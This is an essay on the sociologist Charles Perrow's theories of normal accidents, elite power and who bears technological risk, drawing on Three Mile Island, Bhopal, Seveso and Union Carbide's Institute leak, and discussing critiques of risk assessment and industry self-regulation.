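# Charles Perrow on power and technological risk: who creates it, who bears it, and what this says about AI companies

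## How did Perrow come to explain risk by power?

Charles Perrow (1925–2019) was an American sociologist who studied how organizations such as firms, hospitals and government agencies work, who controls them and how they affect society. His best-known book, *Normal Accidents* (1984), explains why nuclear plants, chemical works and other dangerous systems fail. He made two claims about risk that are easy to confuse. The first, which made him famous, is that some systems are so intricate and fast that serious accidents must sometimes happen, however careful everyone is. The second is that powerful people choose to build such systems, profit from them and leave much of the harm to people who never agreed to it. He called these powerful people elites, a loose term for decision-makers in business, government and the military. Both claims now bear on companies that build artificial intelligence,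 which raise similar questions about who gains from a risky technology and who would be harmed if it failed.

### Organizations and the people who control them

Perrow took his doctorate at Berkeley in 1960 under Philip Selznick, a leader of the "institutional school", whose members studied how organizations acquire values and commitments beyond their official purpose. He did his early fieldwork in juvenile correctional institutions, hospitals and industrial companies. His 1967 article, discussed in the Talking About Organizations podcast episode *Comparative Analysis of Organizations*, compared organizations by their "technology", meaning the work itself and the systems for doing it. Perrow asked how much the work varies and whether staff can handle exceptional cases by standard methods. He was already explaining organizations more by the structure of their tasks than by the character of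 their members, an approach he later applied to a nuclear reactor.

Perrow's textbook *Complex Organizations* went through three editions, in 1972, 1979 and 1986. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), a short essay, he described the first edition as a case for the importance of bureaucracy, against a "human relations" school that then dominated the field and looked mainly at the behavior of leaders and workers. The first edition also argued that power mattered more than Selznick and his school admitted. Perrow found what he called the implicit theme of the earlier editions only with the 1986 edition, in which he pressed for a power analysis. Such an analysis explains what organizations do by asking who controls them and whose interests they serve. He wrote in the essay that he had "not moved from a power analysis since."

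Perrow sets out this view in the final chapter. In *Theorizing about organizations*, a review of the book, the philosopher Daniel Little writes that Perrow sees organizations as a means for some people to control the behavior and products of others. Perrow defines power as the ability of some people to "extract for themselves valued outputs" from a system even though others want the same outputs or would rather put their effort into something else. Little gives the examples of corporations shaping what consumers want and what counts as work, both of which serve one group's interests at another's expense.

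Perrow's explanation does not require elites to know exactly what they are doing. He took the idea of bounded rationality from the organization theorists Herbert Simon and James March, which holds that people decide with limited information, limited understanding and unstable goals. He applied it to elites as well as to their subordinates. In his account, elites can therefore order the building of something that no one, including them, fully understands.

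### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost coolant and partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated asked Perrow for a paper. According to *A Career That's No Accident*, a profile in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he had never thought about industrial accidents before. He had a partly developed theory of power, but he set it aside. "Something other than power was at work here, I quickly decided," Perrow recalled in 2012.

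Instead, he found a combination of two properties. Interactive complexity means that the parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see, for instance because they sit close together, share components or can be monitored only indirectly. Tight coupling means that the system has little slack or time, so one failure quickly causes others. A system can have either property alone. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) gives a dam as an example of tight coupling without complexity, because when it breaks, the damage spreads at once but everyone can see what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or retract a bad decision. Where both properties are present, several small failures can interact in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can stop them. Perrow called the result a normal accident,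 or system accident. "Normal" means that such accidents belong to the nature of the system, though they may be rare.

In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow (1981) described in detail how four failures interacted at the plant. The accident probably began when a faulty valve let water into the condensate polisher, a unit that purifies the water on its way to the steam generators. Two valves that staff had closed for a routine test were still closed, which blocked a backup water supply. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, so coolant drained out of the reactor. The control panel showed the relief valve as shut because its indicator, which the plant had added after an earlier failure, registered only whether a signal had gone to the valve, not the valve's position.

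The operators now had contradictory readings. Pressure was falling in the reactor core but rising in the pressurizer, the vessel that regulates pressure in the cooling system. No instrument directly measured the water level in the core. The operators feared that the pressurizer would fill completely, which could damage the plant, so they cut back the emergency injection of water, as they had been trained to do. Without enough coolant, over half the core melted. The operators also had little time to react, because the steam generators in this make of reactor could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in rival designs.

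Each of the four failures would have been easy to handle alone, and three of them had happened before. Perrow therefore concluded in *Normal Accidents*, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in Little, *High reliability organizations*, 2019). Better instructions do not obviously help, because failures can combine in almost limitless ways. After the accident, the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, told operators to keep the emergency injection running. Perrow reported that within months this advice proved dangerous at another plant, and the instructions went back to nearly what they had been. Little notes that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who studies the same features of systems, is more confident than Perrow that people can manage them.

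Perrow also saw no good way to organize the staff of such a plant. Tight coupling requires central control, because only people at the top can see the whole system and there is no time to consult. But complexity requires decentralized control, because the operators closest to the equipment are the ones who can make sense of a strange interaction. He found that risky systems usually erred toward centralization. He attributed this to designers and managers preferring to keep power at the top, which brought power back into his explanation.

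The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, concluded that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense and that management failures, especially failures to pass on information, readily explain it. He added that Perrow's theory fits few other accidents, and that blaming management protects front-line operators from blame just as well as blaming the system does. Perrow's own article contains evidence that supports Hopkins. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same kind of valve had stuck open and the operators had cut back the same injection of cooling water. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox saw the danger and wrote a memo, which circulated within the company without reaching the plants. Perrow answered that such warnings stand out only in hindsight, since utilities were sending the regulator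 some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year. His reply is fair for warnings in general, but it seems weaker for a warning about this valve and this mistake in this make of reactor.

By 2001 Perrow had conceded part of the point. He wrote that people at all levels of the company running the plant "did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents". But he was alarmed that an accident would eventually have come even if they had. So the best-known normal accident does not quite meet his strict definition, which requires everyone to try hard to be safe, though it still shows how small failures can combine.

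Commercial interests had also helped shape the plant's design. The fast-boiling design let the reactor keep running when the turbine shut down, which saved the owner expensive idle time. American utilities had taken their reactor type from the navy and, in Perrow's words, scaled it up "to an unsafe level to achieve economies of scale". Complexity and coupling explain how the accident unfolded, but people had chosen how complex and tightly coupled the plant would be.

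### Most disasters were avoidable

Perrow meant his theory to explain only some accidents, though it is often taken as a general theory of disaster. He reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which people try very hard to play safe and fail anyway. He called the great majority of accidents "component failure accidents", which are preventable and which investigators can trace to faulty parts, design, procedures or management.

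He put nearly all the famous disasters in that class. In 2001 he listed the Challenger space shuttle explosion and the Chernobyl nuclear accident, both in 1986, the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, and the 1984 toxic gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which by his figures killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. He wrote that none was truly a system accident and that all were "clearly avoidable". He later said the same of BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011. In late 2012 the Japanese utility TEPCO admitted that it had received warnings of the earthquake and tsunami danger and had chosen to ignore them. It also admitted to evading regulations, training workers poorly and failing to prepare for emergencies. Perrow concluded that complexity and coupling contributed to the disaster but did not cause it.

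Power explains why the dangerous systems exist, because elites decide to have them built. It also explains most of the disasters in them, because the people in charge could have prevented those disasters and had reasons not to. Complexity and coupling explain the rest, the accidents that would happen even to a well-meaning and well-run operator. These accidents may be few, but they were the basis for Perrow's most radical recommendation, that society should abandon, shrink or redesign some systems if even the best management cannot rule out a catastrophe.

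In 1984 Perrow expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade, and Chernobyl followed two years later. But by his own account Chernobyl was not a normal accident, so it does little to confirm the theory of complexity behind his forecast.

Perrow also needs a separate argument to get from "avoidable" to "caused by power". Managers can fail through incompetence or bad luck, and he attributed mistakes at Bhopal and the other accidents to designers and workers too. He makes the link mainly through production pressure, meaning pressure to produce more, faster or more cheaply at the expense of safety, which he believed was growing with global competition, privatization and deregulation. He added that accident investigations are rarely disinterested and that the public often pays for the losses. The explanation by power is strong when such pressures are documented, but otherwise calling an accident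 a "management failure" only labels what went wrong.

Perrow also suggested that elites go on building risky systems because owners can run a dangerous plant for decades and see nothing that would change their minds. Catastrophes are hard to produce even when safety is poor, since a toxic cloud, the wind, a sleeping population and a missing warning must all coincide. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases at American plants over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential, but none caused a disaster on that scale.

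### The rise of the large corporation

Perrow's *Organizing America* (2002) explains how elites gained the power to build these systems. It is a history of how large corporations came to dominate the American economy in the nineteenth century. The book came out eighteen years after *Normal Accidents*, so it cannot have shaped the earlier book. (Perrow mistakenly gives the gap as eight years in his 2012 essay.) He saw the connection between the two books only afterwards, but his interest in the history predates *Normal Accidents*. Perrow's *Curriculum Vitae* (2010) lists a grant in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, to study the origins of American industrial bureaucracy.

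Perrow disputed the view that big firms won because they were more efficient. In the standard version, by the business historian Alfred Chandler, managers inside large companies coordinated mass production and distribution better than markets could. Perrow replied by comparing two parts of the textile industry. The cotton mills of New England were huge integrated companies that made cheap cloth, and their technology hardly changed. They owned the towns, the water that drove the machines and, in effect, the workers and their families. They made large profits but were vulnerable to slumps, fires and floods. The industry around Philadelphia was just as large in total, but it was made up of small family firms producing finer, more expensive fabrics. When one of these firms ran out of orders, its workers moved to another nearby and took new techniques with them. Philadelphia's towns had good streets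 and technical schools, which the New England mill towns mostly lacked.

Perrow traced the difference largely to law. Massachusetts favored the accumulation of private capital, so wealthy Bostonians could build giant mills, while Pennsylvania steered money into public services such as transport, which left less for private ventures. Both industries flourished until the end of the century, then declined together under foreign competition and cheaper Southern labor. This supports his case, since the big mills did not drive the small firms out. But small owners could also act together against their workers. *Why the corporation* (2009), Little's review of the book, quotes Perrow's finding that mill owners in Philadelphia met in the early 1830s to fix uniform work rules for all their mills.

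The railroads reached the same end by a different path. They began as small, scattered lines, mostly in public or mixed ownership. From the middle of the century, private owners took them over and merged them until, by Perrow's count, hundreds of companies had become four by 1910. Long hauls brought most of the profit, so the companies organized the economy around national centers for grain, meat and steel, at the expense of regional ones. Some regional lines were safer and more efficient, but the large companies bought them and neglected their innovations. Courts and business-minded legislators removed one restraint after another, whereas in Europe the state and the church had kept private organizations small. Manufacturing was the last to consolidate, and it did so fastest. In a review that shares the book's title, *Organizing America* (2003), Michael Best reports Perrow's argument that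 corporate capitalism became entrenched between 1898 and 1903, as firms in the same industry merged.

The important passage for the theory of risk is at the start of the book, where Perrow wrote that business organizations concentrate wealth and power and leave everyone else to bear "their pollution, crowding, accidents" and the destructive ways of living that they encourage. Accidents are thus one of the harms that large firms can push onto others because they are powerful and, in the United States, lightly regulated. He also called bureaucracy "the best unobtrusive control device that elites ever had", which extends his 1986 analysis of power back to the nineteenth century.

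The American Sociological Association gave the book its Max Weber award in 2003. The economics journalist Robert J. Samuelson, who reviewed *Organizing America* in The Wilson Quarterly, called its argument seductive but unpersuasive. He pointed out that average American income in 1870 was $2,445 in 1990 dollars, only slightly above the European average. By 1913, after big firms had taken over, it had reached $5,301, roughly 40 percent above Europe's. This comparison is weaker evidence against Perrow than it seems, because the United States also had abundant resources and a vast home market, and an average does not show who received the money.

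Samuelson's remark about textiles is harder to answer. New England made cheap cloth for a mass market and Philadelphia made special cloth for a narrower one, so Philadelphia's success does not prove that small firms could have clothed the whole country. Samuelson also doubted that American politicians could have regulated railroads as well as the British and French did, given the rivalry among the states, and he accused Perrow of misreading the Supreme Court's Dartmouth College decision of 1819. Perrow thought it placed chartered corporations above state law, but the Court held only that a state could not alter a charter it had granted. Perrow makes a good case that law and politics helped make American firms so large, but he does not show that an economy of small firms would have been as rich.

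### Concentration

Perrow brought the two lines of work together in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), shifting his focus from how systems fail to how much there is to destroy when they do. He argued that natural disasters, industrial accidents and terrorist attacks were all becoming more harmful because hazardous substances were concentrated at industrial sites, people in risky places, and political power in industries such as communications, finance and transport. In *Why the corporation*, Little links this argument to the earlier history. An economy of large corporations gathers together dangerous processes that a network of smaller producers would have spread out.

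In his 2012 essay, Perrow made modularity the common theme. A modular system is made of separate units, so a failure in one does not spread to the rest. Perrow had recommended this design for dangerous plants, and he now described Philadelphia's textile firms and the regional railroads in similar terms. In finance, his recent example, the United States had forced commercial and investment banking apart after the Depression, which kept some modularity in the system. In 1999 it let one firm do both, and risky, profitable investment banking came to dominate the more cautious commercial banking. Tight coupling spread the failures in the 2008 crisis, but Perrow refused to call it a normal accident because risk assessors, government agencies and investors had warned of it for years. Firms that were making a great deal of money ignored them.

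The link between power and risk is attractive because breaking things up would both spread power and limit damage. But it is partly an analogy, since a small company can run a tightly coupled chemical plant, and dividing an industry among many owners does not make its plants simpler. Perrow himself reported in 2001 that petrochemical companies had handed their most dangerous maintenance work to outside contractors with inexperienced and poorly paid employees, and that accidents had apparently risen as a result. Smaller stores of poison do mean smaller disasters, but whether smaller firms have fewer accidents depends on who trains and supervises the workers.

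Nuclear power remained a difficult problem because nobody could break an existing reactor into harmless pieces. At 81, Perrow told IEEE Spectrum that he had changed his mind about the industry because he now thought plants could be safer than he had believed, and because he had become more afraid of global warming. Six years later, after Fukushima, he wrote that existing nuclear plants should be abandoned.

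## Who creates technological risk, who bears it, and did they agree to it?

Perrow's case against nuclear power rested on who would be hurt, as well as on the chance of an accident. He made this part of the argument in the last chapter of *Normal Accidents* (1984, with an afterword added in 1999), where he turned from how systems fail to what society should do about them. He did not lay it out formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

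1. Elites choose which risky systems to build, and they could choose others.
2. The benefits and the dangers fall on different people. Owners take the profits of a plant, while its neighbors and their descendants may suffer if it fails.
3. The people in danger have little control over the system and often cannot avoid it.
4. A calculation of how likely and how large the harm is cannot show that one group may impose it on another.
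5. A dispute over such a system is therefore a dispute about power, and better calculation will not settle it.

Who decides, who gains and who has control are questions of fact, and the answers fit some systems better than others. The conclusion depends on the moral claim that calculation cannot justify imposing harm.

The argument does not depend on normal accident theory, because preventable accidents, like unavoidable ones, can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Perrow classed the chemical contamination at Love Canal, in New York State, as a component failure accident, and he wrote that the Hooker chemical company knew the waste it had buried there was dangerous.

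### Four classes of victim

Perrow sorted possible victims into four classes. Operators run the system, and he counted other workers on the site in the same class. Users, such as ship passengers or a driver delivering materials to a plant, take part without controlling the system. Bystanders happen to be nearby. Future generations include fetuses as well as people born later, and radiation and toxic chemicals can harm both.

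The claim that the victims consented weakens from operators to users, bystanders and future generations. Operators take the job knowing something of its dangers, earn a wage and work the controls. Even their consent is limited, because they may be unable both to follow every safety rule and to produce enough to keep their jobs, as Ohio University's *Book Review*, a detailed course summary of the book, points out. Users choose to board the ship or plane but then depend on others. Bystanders have made no such choice, and they can't reasonably be told to live elsewhere, because airports and nuclear plants are fairly close to every major city. Nobody can ask future generations for their consent. Perrow also thought that, from operators to future generations, the number of people at risk generally rises, compensation falls and the risks become less well known. In *Accidents, Normal* he judged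 that the risks to operators may be bearable, those to users and bystanders less so, and those to future generations "least of all".

The chemical plant at Seveso in northern Italy, owned by the Swiss drug firm Hoffmann-La Roche, illustrates all four groups. By Perrow's account, the company knew that its process created dioxin, a highly toxic by-product, and refused to allow production in Switzerland. The operators had accepted work at a chemical plant, and they were away on the weekend when the reactor exploded. A driver making a delivery would have chosen to enter the site but could not have controlled the reactor. The safety device protected the plant by venting the poison through a stack, and the poison drifted over the neighboring community. The plant's officials had been told to pay neighbors readily for farm animals that kept dying, but after the explosion they did not tell the community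 what had happened. Such payments are not consent, because people cannot agree to a danger that nobody has explained to them. Dioxin could also harm children born later, who had even less say.

The ranking is less certain than it looks, because operators may also lack the information they need to give real consent. The operators at Three Mile Island had agreed to work at a reactor, but they never received the warning from Davis-Besse. In a true normal accident, even the designers could not have warned the operators.

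### Imposed and accepted risks

Risk specialists already separated voluntary risks, such as hang-gliding, from involuntary ones, such as chemical waste seeping into the ground. Perrow objected that this leaves out who profits. He distinguished risks that profit-making firms impose but could reduce from risks that people accept for pleasure or partly control themselves. His examples of imposed risk included two cars that people chose to buy, though they had no say in the manufacturers' decisions to leave out safety parts. Ford decided not to shield the fuel tank of its Pinto, and General Motors rejected its engineers' warnings that the Corvair would flip over without a $15 stabilizing bar.

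Perrow also distinguished active risks, where a person's own skill can help avoid harm, from passive risks, where it cannot. This distinction differs from the one between voluntary and involuntary risks. Many people have to drive to work, but they have some control over the car. A passenger flying to a vacation has chosen the trip but controls neither the aircraft nor the airways. Perrow thought it reasonable for people to tolerate more danger when driving than when flying as passengers.

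Perrow disagreed with the risk assessors who often treated smoking as a clear case of voluntary, active risk. He pointed out that advertising had surrounded smokers until they were addicted, that airlines had handed out free cigarettes, and that in the Second World War every American field ration held five cigarettes per meal. The government was still spending far more on subsidies to tobacco farmers than on warnings and research. He concluded that nobody should use a smoker's addiction to decide how much industry should spend to protect workers from brown lung, a disease caused by textile dust.

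Perrow thought the market gives people at least a rudimentary way to seek safety from active risks, such as buying better equipment, but that the government must step in for passive risks. He admitted that consumers often ignore known dangers or refuse to pay for safer products. Safer equipment can also attract beginners. When ski slopes and equipment improved, resorts advertised to novices, who then ran into experienced skiers. This example also shows a weakness in the distinction, because one person's active risk can be a passive risk for someone else, such as a pedestrian who has no control over a driver's car.

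### The case against risk assessment

Professional risk assessment was a young field when Perrow attacked it. An essay in The New York Review of Books dates "modern risk-benefit thinking" to 1969. In *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1991) divides risk assessment into three stages: identifying a hazard, estimating the likely harm, and judging whether the danger is acceptable compared with others. Perrow's main complaints are about the third stage.

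Perrow charged that risk assessors count only deaths and dollars. By that measure, fifty people killed on roads across a state count the same as fifty killed in one town of a hundred, though the town's deaths also destroy a community. Cost-benefit analysis also leaves out who gains and who loses. Perrow quoted the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's observation that a project designed only to redistribute wealth would seem to be all costs and no benefits. By the same logic, a plant that enriches distant owners and endangers poor neighbors passes if total gains exceed total losses. *Power*, a teaching page on the ethics of computing, summarizes his view that most risk analysis helps some people think clearly about the risks they will impose on others.

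Perrow also noticed that when some of the field's enthusiasts complained that the public had lost its nerve, they meant its willingness to take risks on corporate technology and military ventures. The same people showed little interest in a guaranteed income, heroin maintenance programs to reduce crime, or bank lending in poor city neighborhoods. These were risky experiments too, but they might have changed who held wealth and power.

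Finally, he accused assessors of treating public fear as a mistake. Before Three Mile Island, experts had described a serious reactor accident as extremely unlikely. The accident might have been the only one in three hundred years or the first of many, and Perrow thought it sensible for the public to doubt the experts' figures at that point. He defined an expert as someone who solves problems faster and better than others but runs "a higher risk than others of posing the wrong problem."

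These charges are too sweeping to describe the whole field. Steven Kelman, a public policy scholar who knew the field, found Perrow's account "oversimplified if at times insightful" in *Beyond Body Counts* (1984). Assessors can separate different kinds of harm or give extra weight to qualities such as dread, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have described ways of doing so. Calculation also matters to people who care about how a society distributes danger, because it can expose unequal treatment that would otherwise stay hidden. Shrader-Frechette reports complaints that US safety rules assumed spending $30,000 for each car passenger's life saved, but $5 million for each steelworker's.

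### What people dread

Perrow's best evidence that public fear has its own logic came from the field he was criticizing. He thought the field's best work was done at Decision Research, a private company in Oregon, though he complained that its researchers hedged on how much the public had to contribute. Their paper *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) started from the concern that efforts to protect people will be misdirected if people misperceive hazards, not from a wish to vindicate the public.

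The team asked students, members of the League of Women Voters and risk experts to judge how risky 30 activities and technologies were. They also rated each risk on nine characteristics, such as whether people face it voluntarily, can control it, know about it and dread it, and whether it could kill many people at once. Experts and laypeople largely agreed on these characteristics but disagreed on overall risk. The experts' judgments of overall risk were unrelated to any of the nine and seemed to follow the death statistics. The researchers could predict the lay judgments almost perfectly from laypeople's ratings of dread and deadliness and their estimates of deaths in a normal year and a disastrous one.

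They then used factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together. The most important group was "dread risk". In Perrow's summary, it combined lack of control, fatal consequences, catastrophic potential, dread, an unfair distribution of risks and benefits (including risks to future generations), and a belief that the risks were growing and hard to reduce. The team later covered about 90 activities. According to *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, an account of this work, respondents overwhelmingly saw nuclear power as involuntary, uncontrollable and unfairly distributed, while cars, which kill far more people a year, raised few such concerns. Almost forty years after the original study, researchers repeated it with a diverse group of US residents and found that the ranking of risks had hardly changed and dread had become more influential.

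Perrow concluded from this that ordinary people consider control and fairness part of risk, and that experts leave them out. He borrowed the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's term "thick description" for the public's view, which includes values, social bonds and doubts about institutions. He thought this view suited system accidents better than the experts' numbers did, because nobody can predict those accidents.

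The research supports him only in part. Unfairness, lack of control and catastrophic potential tend to go together, so the ratings cannot show how much of the fear is an objection to unfairness. They also do not show that the fears are accurate. *Society and Technological Risks*, an encyclopedia entry, states that the public overestimates dramatic dangers such as plane crashes and underestimates ordinary ones such as asthma, probably because the news media prefer drama. Perrow himself wrote in 2001 that unwarranted fears spread easily when risky systems multiply. The sociologist William Freudenburg's polling analyses, which Perrow cites in his 1999 afterword, are more direct evidence for Perrow's argument about power. Freudenburg found that the best predictor of concern about risk was how far people held large organizations accountable for their actions, ahead of political values and technical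 expertise.

### Abandon, restrict or tolerate

Perrow's remedy compares systems on two scales. One is catastrophic potential, which covers both system accidents and component failures. The other is the cost of alternatives, meaning how much society would lose by doing without the system or replacing it. He then sorted the systems into three groups:

| Recommendation | Reasoning | Perrow's examples |
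|---|---|---|
| Abandon | Very high catastrophic potential, affordable alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
| Restrict | Serious dangers, but costlier alternatives or large benefits | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Lower catastrophic potential, very costly alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, driving |

Perrow's ranking of technologies depends partly on who the victims would be. He left operators out of his estimates of catastrophe and counted more than 100 deaths among users as a catastrophe. Nuclear power and weapons ranked worst because they could harm enormous numbers of bystanders and people in future generations. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law objected that this was essentially another body count, though Perrow had condemned body counts. The criticism is fair,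 although Perrow's count does distinguish between groups of victims.

His estimates were also rough, and he called them "impressionistic". He put chemical plants in the most lenient group because he expected accidents there to kill hundreds of bystanders rather than thousands. In December of the year the book came out, the leak at Bhopal killed thousands. The chart depends on the worst case he could imagine, so it has some of the same uncertainty he criticized in professional assessments. By 2001 he was proposing that chemical plants, among other systems, should shrink, move away from populated areas or in some cases close.

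### Objections

The public also benefits from risky systems. People near a power plant use electricity, and people near a chemical plant buy its products and may work there. Perrow's division between those who gain and those who suffer is therefore too sharp, even for future generations, who inherit wealth and knowledge as well as waste. His best reply would be that people can benefit from a risk without agreeing to it. Shrader-Frechette cites a poll in which only 10 to 12 percent of Americans would voluntarily live within a mile of a nuclear plant or hazardous waste facility. Perrow also questioned whether the public needs the extra risk to get the benefit. When American firms wanted looser safety rules to beat Japan in genetic engineering, he answered that the public would get the same products whichever country sold them, and that a lower chance of catastrophe would more than make up for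 the firms' lost profits.

Elected governments can also consent for their citizens, as they do when they raise taxes or build roads. A society could hardly function otherwise, and Perrow needs governments to have this authority because he wants them to restrict or abolish dangerous systems. His better reply is that such consent is only as good as the information and influence citizens have. Little argues in *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019) that regulators often sympathize with the businesses they oversee, and that the public can attend to only a few issues, for a short time and often only in certain places. At Bhopal, according to *Society and Technological Risks*, officials seem to have accepted the danger in order to have a large corporation in the country. They assured the plant's poor neighbors, who had little choice in the matter, that they were safe.

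Shrader-Frechette reports, however, that public opposition defeated about half of the attempts to site oil refineries over ten years, which counts against any claim that elites simply get their way. The high rate of defeat also suggests that risky plants may end up near people who are less able to resist them. Perrow makes a similar complaint about Seveso.

Requiring consent for every risk would also be impractical, because almost everything people do endangers someone. If every pedestrian had to consent to every car, nobody could drive. Perrow avoids this problem by tolerating driving, mining and flying, which all kill people regularly, and abandoning only systems that combine extreme danger to outsiders with affordable alternatives. But this gives consent a smaller role in his argument. Lack of consent makes a risk harder to justify, and the decision then depends on the scale of the possible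 disaster and the cost of avoiding it.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that refusing a technology also imposes risks, because people lose the safety it would have brought and keep the dangers of whatever they use instead. Perrow's chart partly answers this by including the cost of alternatives. But Perrow counted only accidents and left out what he called "run-of-the-mill pollution". He suggested replacing nuclear power with solar power or "safe coal-fired plants", which he wrote had no catastrophic potential. Coal plants do their harm in normal operation, and the harm from their greenhouse gases falls heavily on future generations, the people he thought had the strongest complaint. Wildavsky's objection therefore largely succeeds on energy, and Perrow later moved toward it for a time because he feared global warming.

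Nichols and Wildavsky argued in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each new safety device in a nuclear plant interacts with other parts, sometimes in ways that create new dangers. Perrow had made the same point using the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of metal that safety advisers had insisted on adding broke loose and blocked the coolant, melting some of the fuel. Nichols and Wildavsky took this as a reason to doubt regulators who kept adding devices, while Perrow took it as a reason to doubt the reactors.

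"Elites" may also be too vague to test. If the word covers anyone with the power to build a risky system, then elites build such systems by definition. The book's closing passage, which CAIDA's *normal accidents* reproduces, does little to clarify the term. Perrow wrote there that the problem is not individual motives, but also that these are "systems that elites have constructed, and thus can be changed or abandoned." Both claims can be true if he is describing the pressures that come with certain positions, such as an executive's need to keep a company in business. But he would still have to show that those pressures were present in each case.

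IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) reports that Perrow later listed contact with elites among the features of systems that avoid errors. Chief executives and members of Congress fly often, so they have a personal interest in safe aircraft. If he is right, systems that endanger powerful people should become safer than similar systems that endanger only others. Aviation fits this prediction, but it also has long experience, good error reporting and many organizations watching it, so this example cannot show how much of its safety is due to powerful passengers.

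The political scientist Scott Sagan took a more precise approach in his study of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. He asked which groups inside and around the military had interests that interfered with safety, and found that these interests had weakened training and kept people from learning from accidents. Perrow praised him for investigating the role of group interests rather than assuming it.

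## Why did Perrow distrust industry's promises to police itself?

Perrow thought companies could prevent most accidents in dangerous industries but often fail to, even though an explosion wrecks their equipment, kills their staff and damages their reputation. The usual case for self-regulation, in which an industry sets, checks and enforces its own safety rules, is that these harms give companies good reason to prevent accidents. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow gave three reasons why preventable accidents continue anyway. Production pressure leads people to take chances, accident investigators often have a stake in what they find, and firms can pass the cost of accidents to the public, which he called the socialization of risk.

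### Pressure, blame and cost

The Torrey Canyon oil spill, which Perrow describes in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, is a simple case of production pressure. The tanker's captain had to reach a BP terminal in Wales by high tide or wait five days. He took a shortcut through the Scilly Islands that saved about six hours. He ran at full speed there, and fishing boats delayed his last turn. When he ordered the turn, the helm was still on automatic. The ship spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow admitted nobody knows why the captain made each choice, but the timetable had left him less room for error.

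Cost-cutting also distorted the petrochemical industry's safety record, which left out deaths among the outside contractors who did the riskiest maintenance. "Both risks and statistics are thus exported," Perrow wrote. A company could report a better record without making the work safer, which is a serious problem if the public has to rely on the industry's own figures.

Investigators usually blame operators first, including pilots and ships' officers. Perrow thought this suited owners, because a careless operator needs only retraining or replacement, while a faulty design may need a complete overhaul. His graduate student Leo Tasca examined four ship collisions that had led to lawsuits. In all four, the official investigators neglected or ignored facts that would have made the shipowner liable, and the injured parties won in court. This is a small sample, and lawsuits that succeed at trial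 are probably the ones where the owner was most clearly at fault. Perrow also suspected that shipping was worse than aviation, because it had weak unions and few other organizations strong enough to challenge the owners.

Perrow's example of the socialization of risk was Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. It collected premiums in dozens of currencies and found that it could make more money by trading them than by judging risks well. So it hired more traders, cut the number of property inspectors, and encouraged the remaining inspectors to sign up risky properties for the premiums. Trading profits more than covered the extra claims, but the public had to live with more fires and explosions. Insurers had long pushed their customers to be careful, and Perrow believed that this important private check was weakening, though one company's behavior does not show how far this had gone.

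### The incentive in figures

An invented example shows why a well-informed, law-abiding firm might still build something too dangerous. Suppose a plant would earn its owner $50 million over its lifetime and benefit nobody else. The plant also has a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cause $10 billion in damage. The owner would pay only $1 billion of that, because the company is worth no more.

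| | For the firm | For society, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the plant | $50 million | $50 million |
| Average loss from disaster | 1% of $1 billion = $10 million | 1% of $10 billion = $100 million |
| Result | $40 million gain | $50 million loss |

The firm builds the plant, although society would be better off without it. The firm would also turn down a $20 million safety system that halved the chance of disaster, because on average the system would save the firm only $5 million, even though it would save society $50 million. Of every 100 such plants, 99 would never have the disaster, so nearly every manager who made this choice would seem to have been right.

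Perrow's remedy was to make firms pay for their accidents. In the example, the firm would lose interest in the plant if it expected to pay more than half of the damage. But a court can't collect $5 billion from a company worth $1 billion. When the possible damage exceeds what a company is worth, liability has to be combined with rules that apply before anything goes wrong or with compulsory insurance, which helps only if the insurer still inspects.

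### Union Carbide in West Virginia

Perrow used a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, to show how unreliable safety verdicts can be. By his account, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspected the plant shortly before the leak and declared it very safe. After the leak, OSHA found "an accident waiting to happen" and fined the company. Perrow put the leak eighteen months after the Bhopal disaster at another Union Carbide plant, but it came about eight months after, on August 11, 1985 (Coppock, *Communicating Corporate Disaster*).

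The company had said only months earlier that a disaster like Bhopal could not happen at Institute. It had spent about $5 million on safety in the unit that made methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal. The 1985 leak came from a different unit, where steam had been heating a tank that the operators believed was empty. A supervisor used a computer program to predict the cloud's path, and the program wrongly showed the cloud staying inside the plant. Hospitals treated 134 people and admitted 28. According to Coppock, the neighborhood was mostly Black, and the company had not hired Black workers until a few years earlier, so most neighbors had faced the plant's dangers without being able to work there.

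Perrow's version of the inspection also needs correcting. *Statement by the U.S. Department of Labor Secretary William E. Brock* (Brock, 1986), a press release, lists OSHA's earlier visit as an inspection of the methyl isocyanate unit that ended in March 1985. The unit that leaked did not begin making its pesticide ingredient, aldicarb, at Institute until May. So the inspectors had checked the unit that resembled the one in the last disaster, but had not approved the process that failed, a hazardous one that the company started later elsewhere on the site. This is better evidence of limited inspection than of a regulator that could not recognize danger.

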